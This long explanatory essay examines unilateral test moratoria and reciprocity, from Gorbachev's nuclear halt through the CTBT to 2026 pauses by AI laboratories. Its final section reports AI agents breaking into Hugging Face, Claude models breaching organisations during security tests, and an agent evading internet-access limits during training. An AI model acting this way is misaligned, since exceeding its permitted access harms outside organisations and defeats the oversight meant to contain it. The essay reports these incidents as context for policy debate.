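The best evidence of Soviet thinking at the end of the halt is a secret memorandum of 8 December 1986, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1986). Seven officials signed it, including the foreign minister, the defence minister, the head of the KGB and Dobrynin, who had left Washington for a senior party post. The party leadership adopted a resolution on the matter on 14 December.

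The seven wrote that the moratorium had been of "great importance in political terms" even though the United States had refused to join. They did not claim that it had changed minds in the Reagan administration or brought a test ban closer. They feared that a longer halt "might cause harm" to Soviet security while American tests continued, and they also expected some political damage, which they did not describe.

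The officials planned to resume testing without appearing to want to. The Soviet Union would wait for the first American test of 1987, so that Washington would appear responsible for ending the moratorium. It would offer to stop again at any time if the United States did, and to begin full negotiations at once on a ban that could be reached in stages. It would also keep the number of tests in 1987 close to the level before the moratorium, to avoid a repetition of 1961 and preserve what the officials called the "positive foreign policy result".

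The officials noted that Western newspapers and broadcasters gave their fullest analysis of world events at the end of the week, so they proposed to broadcast the statement on 11 or 18 December and print it the next day. They wanted to give advance notice to friendly governments, the six countries that had appealed for a test ban, and the heads of the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

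The Soviet government issued its statement on Thursday 18 December. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Will End Freeze on Nuclear Arms Tests*, the government spoke of "serious sacrifices", attacked American work on X-ray lasers, and promised to halt testing again "on any day of any month" if the United States stopped. Gorbachev had announced earlier extensions himself, but this time he left the news to a television announcer. The Soviet Union carried out 23 tests in 1987, by the standard tallies, fewer than in 1984 and far fewer than in the surge of 1961.

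The memorandum confirms that Soviet leaders valued the halt as publicity. It is also evidence that they thought it militarily risky, since they had no need to exaggerate the risk to one another. Soviet officials had hinted at this in public, and American government analysts collected the hints in a report of 20 August 1986, now in the Reagan Library's *USSR* file on Gorbachev's speeches. In June Nikolai Chervov, a general who spoke for the General Staff on arms control, had said that the side that stops testing "falls significantly behind". Alexander Bovin, an outspoken columnist for the newspaper Izvestiya, doubted on television that "our military comrades are happy about it". Gorbachev mentioned letters from worried citizens, and after his August speech the party summoned officials and editors to a meeting on how to present the decision.

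The analysts concluded that Gorbachev was mainly addressing Western critics of Reagan but might face pressure at home to resume testing. Although Soviet officials arguably had good reason to advertise their sacrifice, American officials had a plausible account of it by the summer of 1986 and did not change their policy.

### Congress and the scientists

The halt had more influence on the House of Representatives. In February 1986 the House voted 268 to 148 for a resolution asking Reagan to seek ratification of the two treaties and to resume talks on a comprehensive ban. Reagan complained that the vote undercut American efforts to reach a wider arms agreement.

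On 8 August the House went further, voting 234 to 155 to attach an amendment to a defence bill. The amendment would have withheld money during 1987 for tests above one kiloton, provided that the Soviet Union observed the same limit and accepted monitoring equipment on its territory. One part of the American government was trying to reciprocate conditionally, against the wishes of another. The amendment would still have allowed very small tests, which were the hardest to detect.

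House leaders dropped the amendment in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik, because they did not want to appear to weaken Reagan's negotiating position. In return, Reagan promised to put the two treaties before the Senate early in 1987, with the reservation that they could take effect only when he was satisfied with verification.

How much of this Gorbachev caused is uncertain. A popular movement for a nuclear freeze had been pressing Congress since the early 1980s, and in 1984, a year before the halt, the Senate had urged Reagan to seek ratification and resume test-ban talks. In December 1985, 46 senators, 12 of them Republicans, wrote to him asking for talks. But the August amendment, unlike the earlier appeals, depended on Soviet restraint, because members could vote to limit American tests without giving the Soviet Union a lead only while it was not testing.

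In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to monitor the main American and Soviet test sites as an experiment in verification. By July American seismologists had set up instruments at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, and they later added two more stations in the region.

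There were no Soviet explosions to record, so the scientists measured earthquakes and background noise. These measurements were useful because the smallest explosion a station can detect depends on how well the local rock carries vibrations and how quiet the ground is, and Western scientists had little such data from inside the Soviet Union. The results suggested that stations there could detect very small explosions, though a country might still try to muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavern.

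Allowing the stations was also a concession, because Soviet negotiators had for decades treated most inspection as a cover for spying. Now Moscow was letting a private American group place instruments near its main test site. This was easier to allow during the halt, when the instruments had nothing secret to record. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987, it made the Americans switch off their equipment during tests. The stations had shown what instruments inside the country could do, but they were not yet a working system for monitoring Soviet tests.

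### From the halt to joint measurements

Official talks began while the Soviet halt was still in force. Bidgood and Revill count six meetings of testing experts in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987. The Americans wanted to discuss how to verify earlier treaties, while the Soviets wanted to discuss a test ban. In August 1986 a Soviet spokesman said that the experts' latest meeting had been disappointing because the Americans would not discuss "the essence of the matter".

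In September 1987 the two governments agreed to start full negotiations, in stages, by December. The first stage was verification of the existing treaties, which Washington had wanted since before the halt. A comprehensive ban became a distant goal. Moscow had already begun to move towards the American agenda in December 1986, when it said it would accept interim limits on the number and size of tests as a start.

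The main technical dispute was about yield. Seismologists can estimate the size of an explosion from its tremor, but the estimate depends on local geology, and some American officials believed that the Soviet Union was exceeding 150 kilotons. They favoured CORRTEX, a method in which technicians lower a cable into the ground near the nuclear device and estimate the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes and shortens the cable. Because the cable must be near the device, foreign technicians have to work at the test site. Reagan (1986), in *Statement Announcing a United States Proposal on Nuclear Testing Limitations*, urged immediate talks on verification and invited Soviet experts to examine CORRTEX at a test in Nevada that April. Gorbachev did not accept the invitation.

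Two years later the two governments did something very similar in the Joint Verification Experiment. After experts had visited each other's test sites in January 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each team used a cable in the ground, and both countries compared the results with seismic estimates.

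The experiment helped negotiators write new verification rules for the treaties of 1974 and 1976. Each side gained the right to take its own measurements on site when the other planned a weapons test above 50 kilotons. Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed the rules in June 1990, and the treaties came into force that December.

Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium contributed to this by reviving the subject of test limits. This is plausible because Moscow's campaign and the votes in Congress made it awkward for Reagan to offer nothing. But the agreements themselves resemble the American counteroffer much more than Gorbachev's proposal. They grew out of Reagan's suggestion to the United Nations in September 1984, ten months before the halt, that the two countries exchange visits to test sites. They allowed both countries to continue testing bombs ten times as powerful as the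 one dropped on Hiroshima. Gorbachev accepted in 1988 roughly what Reagan had offered in 1985, so if either leader reciprocated, it was Gorbachev.

### Whether persistence reduced distrust

The political scientist Alan Collins, who has studied Gorbachev's policy as an application of GRIT, takes a more favourable view. In a passage that Bidgood and Revill quote, he argues that Soviet willingness to persist with the ban despite American resistance "did begin to dismantle Western suspicion". Osgood had recommended continuing in this way for a considerable period without an answer. Goldstein and Freeman make the similar but narrower claim that the moratorium gave the Soviet Union a more peaceful image with the American public, allied countries and a few officials in the Reagan administration.

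The critics' claim that the halt was propaganda is weaker than their claim that it achieved little. Publicity certainly mattered to Gorbachev, but most of it came with the first announcement. If he had wanted only publicity, he could have resumed testing in January 1986, blamed Reagan and spared his own designers another year without tests. That April, he asked visiting American congressmen why, if his proposals were propaganda, Washington did not test his intentions by accepting them. The idea had some merit, but accepting would have required the US government to stop testing when it wanted to continue.

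The claim about results is harder to dismiss. By the standard tallies, the United States carried out 14 tests in both 1986 and 1987 and 15 in 1988, so Soviet restraint had no visible effect on the pace of American testing. The halt produced no new limits while it lasted. Nineteen months ought to be long enough to count as a trial under the "considerable period" in Osgood's rules, and the United States did not take the step Gorbachev asked for.

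Collins could answer that he is describing trust, which may grow before it changes policy. But Gorbachev took many other steps that could earn trust in those years. In September 1986 his government accepted on-site inspections of conventional forces in Europe, and in December 1987 he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more missiles than the United States did. He announced large troop cuts in 1988 and withdrew from Afghanistan by early 1989. Any of these steps might have impressed a suspicious observer more than the moratorium. This variety is consistent with GRIT as a whole, but it makes the test halt's contribution almost impossible to isolate.

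Collins's case would be stronger with records of particular sceptics who changed their minds because the Soviet Union kept to its moratorium. Goldstein and Freeman's "few" officials are a start, but most of their evidence is about publics and allies, who did not decide whether the United States tested. Congress could decide, because it controlled the money. The House passed another one-kiloton limit in 1987, after Soviet testing had resumed, and Congress again used its control of funding in the American law of 1992.

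## The test moratoria that spread after 1990

Four years after Gorbachev's halt ended unanswered, the nuclear powers began to stop testing one after another. By the summer of 1996 all five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear powers had stopped, though no treaty yet required them to. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then declared halts of their own. The dates are consistent with the chain of imitation that Osgood hoped for, but leaders' statements at the time support only some of the links.

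| State | Last test | How it stopped | Did it cite another state's restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 24 October 1990 | Stopped quietly, then declared a one-year halt in October 1991 | Declared it in a reply to American arms cuts, which did not cover testing |
| Britain | 26 November 1991 | Lost the use of the American test site | No, and ministers wanted to continue |
| United States | 23 September 1992 | Congress imposed a halt, and Clinton extended it | Sponsors in Congress did, but Bush objected |
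| France | 27 January 1996 | Suspended tests in April 1992, resumed in September 1995, then stopped for good | In 1992 it asked others to follow its own example |
| China | 29 July 1996 | Declared a halt from the next day | No, it cited appeals from states without nuclear weapons |
| India | 13 May 1998 | Declared a halt after its tests | No |
| Pakistan | 30 May 1998 | Declared a halt in June | Followed India into testing and then into a halt |

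### How Soviet testing ended

The last Soviet test took place on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. It consisted of eight charges with a combined yield of 70 kilotons, according to *Rusia advierte contra la reanudación de pruebas nucleares en el mundo* (2026), a news-agency report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Nobody announced that it would be the last, and almost a year later the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Calls for End to All Nuclear Testing* described the Soviet halt as an undeclared moratorium.

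The Soviet Union stopped testing mainly because of protest, which Gorbachev's political reforms had made possible. American restraint cannot explain the halt, because the United States carried out eight tests in 1990 and seven in 1991, by the standard tallies. Soviet testing had already fallen from 16 tests in 1988 to seven in 1989 and one in 1990. In February 1989 the Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded a movement against the Semipalatinsk site after radioactive gas leaked from a test there. The last explosion at the site took place that October. The site closed on 29 August 1991 after 456 tests, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. The Soviet Union still had a test site at Novaya Zemlya, but Nordic governments and people in the Russian north objected to its use as well.

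### The exchange of 1991

Gorbachev turned this quiet halt into a declared one during a much larger exchange of unilateral steps. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced on television that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched theatre nuclear weapons, which were meant for use within a region such as Europe. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, take its bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles. He promised to do this whether or not Moscow responded, and listed parallel steps he hoped it would take.

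The opening of Bush's *Address to the Nation on Reducing United States and Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (1991) focuses on the Soviet turn towards democracy and mentions no Soviet arms initiative. Bidgood and Revill attribute Bush's decision to cut weapons largely to the failed coup against Gorbachev that August, which had left Washington worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. Bush also wanted to save money. Some of the weapons were easy to give up, since the Navy already wanted nuclear-armed Tomahawk missiles off its surface ships and the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, considered one of the cancelled missiles "a terrible program".

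Gorbachev answered on 5 October. He closely matched many of Bush's steps, including the removal of tactical weapons from ships, and offered to cut the Soviet strategic arsenal below the limits of START, the arms reduction treaty the two countries had signed in July. He also declared a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

The arms cuts are the clearest case of reciprocity so far. Gorbachev replied in eight days and followed Bush's list closely. His foreign policy adviser, Anatoly Chernyaev, recorded that many senior Soviet political and military officials doubted that the American offer was genuine and had to be persuaded to respond. This suggests that Gorbachev was not just announcing cuts that were already planned.

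It also shows when a signal can work. In the threshold model, these officials had a low p, but the Soviet Union stood to gain from joining, so a more favourable estimate of American sincerity could change the decision. A Soviet defence official calculated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles during a deepening economic crisis. Both countries had largely finished a modernisation cycle. Bush had also avoided the mistake of 1985 by sending Gorbachev a summary and telephoning him before going on television.

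The cuts were less of a sacrifice than they appeared from the lists. A CIA assessment from that October, reproduced in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, noted that the 503 missiles Gorbachev said he was taking off alert included some that Soviet forces had already deactivated. Neither side inspected the other's work on tactical weapons, and American officials later complained that Russia had not completed all of its work.

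Bush departed from Osgood's rules by specifying what he wanted, which Osgood thought would sound like a demand, but he did not make his own cuts depend on getting it. The request seems to have helped, since it gave Soviet officials a list to work from. Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties*, call such steps reciprocal unilateral measures and compare three strategies for producing them: GRIT, tit-for-tat and conditional reciprocity, in which the initiator acts only if the rival does something specified. They also find that the two sides had usually talked before a unilateral step that drew a response.

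The test halt was a new initiative within Gorbachev's reply, because Bush had neither offered to stop testing nor asked Moscow to. Three days after Bush's address, Gorbachev had used the opening to revive an old aim, calling for an end to all tests. A Soviet record of progress on the October measures, published by the National Security Archive, lists the halt alongside the weapons cuts and presents the Soviet effort as greater than the American one. However, the Soviet Union had not tested for nearly a year, so the declaration required little of it. Bush did not stop American tests in response.

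### The law of 1992

Members of Congress responded within weeks by introducing bills for a one-year American halt that would lapse if the Soviet Union tested. Bidgood and Revill cite the physicist Frank von Hippel, who attributes the legislation to Gorbachev's halt and Boris Yeltsin's continuation of it after the Soviet Union dissolved. The bills' terms support his account, because they copied the length of the Soviet halt and made American restraint conditional on it. Congress had tried a similar exchange in 1986, during Gorbachev's earlier moratorium.

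A broader measure, the Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment to an energy and water funding bill, became law on 2 October 1992. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), it banned tests until 1 July 1993, set conditions for resuming them, and banned them again after September 1996 unless another nation tested. Between the two bans, the government could carry out up to 15 tests, mainly to check safety improvements, and had to give Congress a plan for reaching a comprehensive test ban by the end of September 1996.

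Bush signed the bill but called the testing section "highly objectionable". He complained that it would make American tests depend on another country's actions instead of American security needs, which amounted to an objection to reciprocity. The bill also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state, and the presidential election was a month away. The American halt was therefore Congress's response to the Soviet one, and Bush would have preferred to continue testing.

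Britain relied on the Nevada site, so the American halt stopped British testing too. Ministers disliked this but had nowhere else to test. The British government had not chosen restraint, although its case looks like restraint spreading from an ally.

The next few steps came close to a real sequence of responses. In October 1992 Yeltsin extended the Russian halt to mid-1993, when the first American ban was due to expire. On 3 July 1993 President Clinton announced that he would not use the tests the law allowed him. He extended the American halt to September 1994, provided that no other nation tested, and asked the other nuclear powers to do the same. Russia and France continued their halts, but China tested on 5 October.

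Clinton had warned that if another nation tested, he would order preparations for American tests and ask Congress to approve the tests. He ordered the preparations but never carried out a test. He extended the halt again in March 1994 and in January 1995, when he said it would last until a comprehensive treaty took effect, provided that states signed one by the end of September 1996. By then he was following Osgood's rule on persistence more closely than the condition he had set.

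### France, China and South Asia

France's first halt began on 8 April 1992, when the prime minister, Pierre Bérégovoy, told parliament that President François Mitterrand had suspended that year's tests. He said France would check at the start of 1993 whether others had followed its example. France was presenting itself as an initiator, although the Soviet Union had stopped testing 18 months earlier. The governing Socialists also had a domestic reason for the halt, because two green parties had won about 14% of the vote in regional elections the previous month.

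Jacques Chirac, who succeeded Mitterrand in May 1995, ended the halt within weeks. He announced eight tests in French Polynesia, saying France needed them to guarantee its weapons and to move to computer simulation. Protests followed across the Pacific and Europe, with riots in Tahiti and boycotts of French wine. France carried out six of the tests between September 1995 and January 1996, then stopped and dismantled the site. Three years of restraint by the United States and Russia had not persuaded Chirac to forgo the data. The hostile reaction may have shortened the series, though Chirac said the results had made the last two tests unnecessary.

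China kept testing during the moratoria. It carried out nine tests after the last Soviet one, seven of them after Bush signed the American law. Its designers were working on smaller warheads for a new generation of mobile missiles, and with 45 Chinese tests by 1996, they had far less data than their American or Russian counterparts. Chinese officials argued that their country had tested much less than the others and would stop when a treaty was ready. China conducted its last test on 29 July 1996 and declared a halt from the following day. The government described the decision as a response to appeals from states without nuclear weapons.

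Those states had considerable influence by then, because in May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a statement by a group of campaigning organisations, explains that they extended it on the basis of a commitment to finish negotiating a test ban by 1996. The nuclear powers were therefore stopping partly to keep a bargain with countries that were not testing. China tested four days after the decision and Chirac announced his series of tests a month later, but the bargain gave both governments a date by which they expected to finish.

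India and Pakistan adopted moratoria only after both had tested in 1998. India announced five explosions on 11 and 13 May, its first since 1974. Pakistan responded with tests on 28 and 30 May, despite strong American pressure not to. India had by then declared a moratorium, and Pakistan declared one in June. Each had obtained the data and prestige it wanted before stopping. At Lahore in February 1999, the two governments recorded their separate moratoria in a joint document, with an exception for extraordinary events that endangered either country's supreme interests. Both moratoria have lasted through several military crises between the two countries.

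### What reciprocity does not explain

Neither the United States nor Russia resumed testing in response to the French and Chinese tests. If each halt had depended on everyone else's, the Chinese tests of 1993 to 1996 should have brought back American testing, and the French tests should have given Washington and Moscow a further excuse to resume. American and Russian leaders may have cared only about each other's tests, but Clinton's public condition had covered tests by any nation. More likely, both countries had lost much of their interest in testing.

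The end of the Cold War reduced the value of new weapons, and the Congressional Research Service (2002) links the growing pressure for a treaty to the declining need for improved warheads. American testing was already falling before the law and was down to six tests a year by 1992. Russia had little money for a new arms programme and had lost its main test site when Kazakhstan became independent. In the threshold model, L had fallen for both countries, because neither feared that the other would gain a decisive lead from a few secret or sudden tests. Russia in particular might have stopped even if the United States had not.

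Computer simulation helps explain why the United States never resumed testing more than why it stopped. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush doubted that he could do without tests but had to accept a law limiting them, and the substitute for testing was developed during the halt. Since 1993 the government has maintained its weapons through what it calls stockpile stewardship, according to the Congressional Research Service. Scientists take warheads apart, study how their materials age, and combine old test data with laboratory experiments and computer models. The most powerful of the computers arrived years after the last test.

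The programme also depends on earlier tests, since a model of an exploding warhead is only as reliable as the measurements scientists can compare it with. The United States had carried out 1,054 tests, by its own count. France said publicly that it wanted its last series to provide such measurements. The states with the most data could therefore stop sooner, so the order in which the five stopped is weaker evidence that they were following one another's example. Britain is only a partial exception, since its designers had access to some American results.

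Reciprocity still played a part. The Soviet halt gave members of Congress a condition they could write into a bill, and it removed the argument that Moscow would pull ahead if only the United States stopped testing. The later Russian and American extensions made it easier for each government to resist its own weapons laboratories. But both governments' need to test was already shrinking, and their restraint did not persuade China, whose need was not shrinking, to stop testing.

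### Why the treaty is not in force

Negotiators in Geneva finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the summer of 1996. It bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. India blocked its adoption in Geneva because the text set no timetable for the existing nuclear powers to disarm. The treaty's supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. It opened for signature two weeks later.

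As of November 2026, 188 states have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 have ratified it. It can take effect only when it has been ratified by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear weapons or reactors that might help them make some. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, counts 35 ratifications among them. Of the other nine, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

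Britain, China and Russia had wanted the rule so that no potential nuclear power could stay outside while they were bound. But the rule also gives every state on the list a veto, including some that have little to do with one another.

The American refusal to ratify is the most important. Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997, but Jesse Helms, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, would not take it up. When the full Senate voted in October 1999, 48 senators were in favour and 51 against, well short of the two-thirds required. Opponents doubted that anyone could verify the ban or that stockpile stewardship, then six years old, could replace tests indefinitely. Several other holdouts can cite the American refusal as a reason to wait. Russia gave a similar reason when it withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that it wanted the same status as the United States, which had declared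 under Trump's first administration that it would not seek ratification.

The treaty still has some legal effect. Under international law, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose before it enters into force. In its statement, the Arms Control Association argues that this rule already forbids signatories to test, and notes that in 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council agreed that a test would defeat the treaty's object or purpose. The rule also covers Russia, which withdrew its ratification but not its signature. But no court or inspector can enforce the rule, and a state could escape it by announcing that it no longer intended to become a party.

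### What the monitoring network can detect

The organisation in Vienna that prepares for the treaty is already building its network, although the treaty has not taken effect. In an interview with Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (16 November 2026), the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said that more than 90% of the 337 planned facilities were ready. Russia's 32 facilities still send data.

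The network combines seismometers with underwater microphones, barometers sensitive to very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere, and air samplers that collect radioactive particles and gases. Only the samplers can prove that an explosion was nuclear, because a large enough conventional explosion can produce the other signals. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, had a yield below 1 kiloton. Seismic stations located the explosion within hours, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon that was consistent with a release from the test site.

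The network was designed to detect explosions about the size of that test anywhere in the world, and in well-covered regions its stations can detect considerably smaller ones. No government could now hide tests like those of 1958 or 1985, so it would be very difficult to cheat on the scale needed to develop a new large warhead.

A country can still muffle a nuclear test by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, where the blast pushes mainly against air and passes less energy into the rock. In 1966 American scientists tried this in a salt cavern in Mississippi and reduced the seismic signal by a factor of roughly 70. In 2026 the United States imitated the method in Nevada with conventional explosive about 300 metres down, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear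 Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that the aim was to learn to detect the kind of testing that Washington suspects China of doing.

The other gap concerns experiments that barely shake the ground. All five recognised nuclear powers accept that the treaty forbids any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. They may still carry out subcritical experiments, in which scientists compress plutonium with ordinary explosive without starting such a reaction. From outside the site, a permitted experiment can look the same as one that releases nuclear energy equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT. On-site inspections could help settle some doubts, but they cannot begin until the treaty takes effect. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were rehearsing such an inspection in Namibia.

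### Threats to resume

American accusations concern this second gap. The Congressional Research Service (2020) reported that the State Department believed Russia had carried out nuclear experiments with more than zero yield and questioned whether China had observed the zero-yield standard. The United States has since accused China of a specific test in 2020. Russia and China deny the accusations, and nobody outside the three governments can properly check either side's claims.

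On 30 October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Department of War, his new name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Energy Department is responsible for testing nuclear warheads, and that some listeners thought he meant missiles. A few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Trump repeated his claim that other countries were testing in secret.

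Vladimir Putin replied that if the United States carried out a full nuclear test, Russia would do the same. Kommersant's September 2026 report *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний* adds that the defence ministry and the state nuclear company were instructed to prepare the Novaya Zemlya site in case it was needed. According to the report, the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia still observes the 1990 halt and called Trump's order a direct threat to the worldwide moratorium.

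Little in American law would prevent a test. The 1992 clause is still on the books, as Counsel Stack's *Testing of nuclear weapons* shows, but it lifts the ban once any foreign state tests after September 1996, and India did so in May 1998. Congress wrote that condition to protect the United States if a rival cheated, and few members had India in mind. Since India's test, the American halt has rested on presidential policy, the country's duty as a signatory of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and Congress's control of funding.

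By mid-November 2026 neither country had carried out the threat. In September Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said the Trump administration had taken no active steps towards explosive tests that year, but he believed it was still exploring its options (*The CTBT at 30*, 2026). On 15 November ABC Color quoted a Russian envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, as saying it would be "too optimistic" to completely rule out a return to testing.

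Reciprocity now serves mainly as a threat to test if the other side does. Russia promises to refrain as long as the United States does, and Trump asks only for equal terms. These positions are compatible in principle and resemble tit-for-tat more than GRIT, but the two governments disagree about what has already happened. Trump's condition depends on whether he believes Russia and China are testing underground, so a mistaken accusation could justify a test that Russia would regard as the first.

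The United States has a stronger interest in avoiding this than it had in 1985. The experts Losey consulted for *Experts* (2025) agreed that other countries would follow a full American test with their own and use the chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. China would have the most to learn, since it has carried out fewer than one test for every 20 American ones. Reagan thought a halt would preserve a Soviet advantage, but the present halt preserves an American one, so a government that understood this would not need much trust in other countries to prefer the halt.

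Better evidence could still reduce the danger from false alarms. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who then ran the American nuclear weapons agency, proposed that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to observe one another's subcritical experiments. That would address the specific dispute without waiting for 44 ratifications. Kimball has pressed for such measures, which each government could also offer at its own site without the others' agreement. None has yet opened its experiments to a rival in this way.

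### The halt to anti-satellite tests

A more recent moratorium shows that support can spread to other countries without reaching a rival. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. These tests scatter debris that can damage other spacecraft for years. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites five months earlier, leaving more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track.

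Canada and New Zealand made the same promise within months. Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea and others followed, bringing the total to nearly 40 states. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against and India abstaining. These three are the only countries besides the United States that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, and none has made the promise.

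The states that followed were mostly American allies with no such tests to give up, so their promises strengthened a norm but removed no weapons. The United States gave up little, since it had shown in 2008 that a ship-based interceptor could hit a satellite, and it kept the interceptors. Russia and China objected that the pledge left such weapons in place, and they favoured their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space. Sarah Erickson, in the collection of short essays that accompanies Bidgood and Revill, argues that further UN resolutions and regular reporting could make the commitments look more permanent. That might help with a state that doubts American intentions, but Russia and China have also said that they want a different agreement.

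## AI laboratories that paused in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each halted part of their work on safety grounds. The two compete closely, and both are frontier laboratories, meaning that they train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. As with a nuclear test moratorium, each company announced its own halt and could end it when it chose.

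A "pause" can apply to any of several activities. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Developers then improve the model through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. They test it, use it inside the company and eventually release it. A company that postpones a release gives up revenue but can go on improving the model in private. If it postpones pretraining instead, it can still sell everything it has already made, and the harm to its business comes later, when its next model arrives late.

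### Promises that depended on rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June the company said in a paper, *When AI builds itself*, that it would expect to slow down if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Both positions made restraint depend on competitors and did not oblige Anthropic to go first.

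Many people in the industry were uneasy about this dependence. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They said each company and country was under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow".

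The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of AI development deliberately. They did not ask their employers to stop anything. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, added that this would work only if countries did it together and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

### Halts after the summer's incidents

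The first pauses followed incidents involving AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during security tests.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's September post, *Path to Astra*, describes a narrower halt, in which the company paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside firms and had suspended its riskier reinforcement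 learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of its agents evaded limits on internet access during training. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the pause had no fixed end date. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Webtekno's Turkish report *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* noted that two months later it was still unclear whether the September pause had ended.

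These pauses are poor evidence of one laboratory following another. Each company stopped activities that had gone wrong in its own systems, and would have had reason to do so even without competitors. The pauses overlapped in August because similar failures had become known at both companies within about ten days.

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, cites a Bloomberg report that by 11 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed a possible voluntary safety pause, coordinated with other laboratories, at a staff meeting. Agreement with competitors might be difficult to reach.

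Siddiqui was sceptical, and noted that OpenAI was short of computing power. Demand for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had been so heavy that the company had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of computing power gives up less by halting a training run, because it may be able to use some of the same machines to serve paying customers. The shortage makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much OpenAI gave up by pausing, but it does not show that the safety reasons were false, since the incidents were real.

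### The pledge to admit outside evaluators

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face suggested to him that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned with human intentions, could do catastrophic damage. He thought this might be possible within six to twelve months.

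Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He said this pacing did not mean halting training. If slowing down gave researchers even one or two more years before models reached critical levels of capability, he argued, they could greatly reduce the danger. He thought the idea had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the risks of powerful ones.

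Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to coordinate and limit the rate of progress. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express explains that this would need a waiver from competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. The third step was to attempt coordination with China, rising through four levels from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

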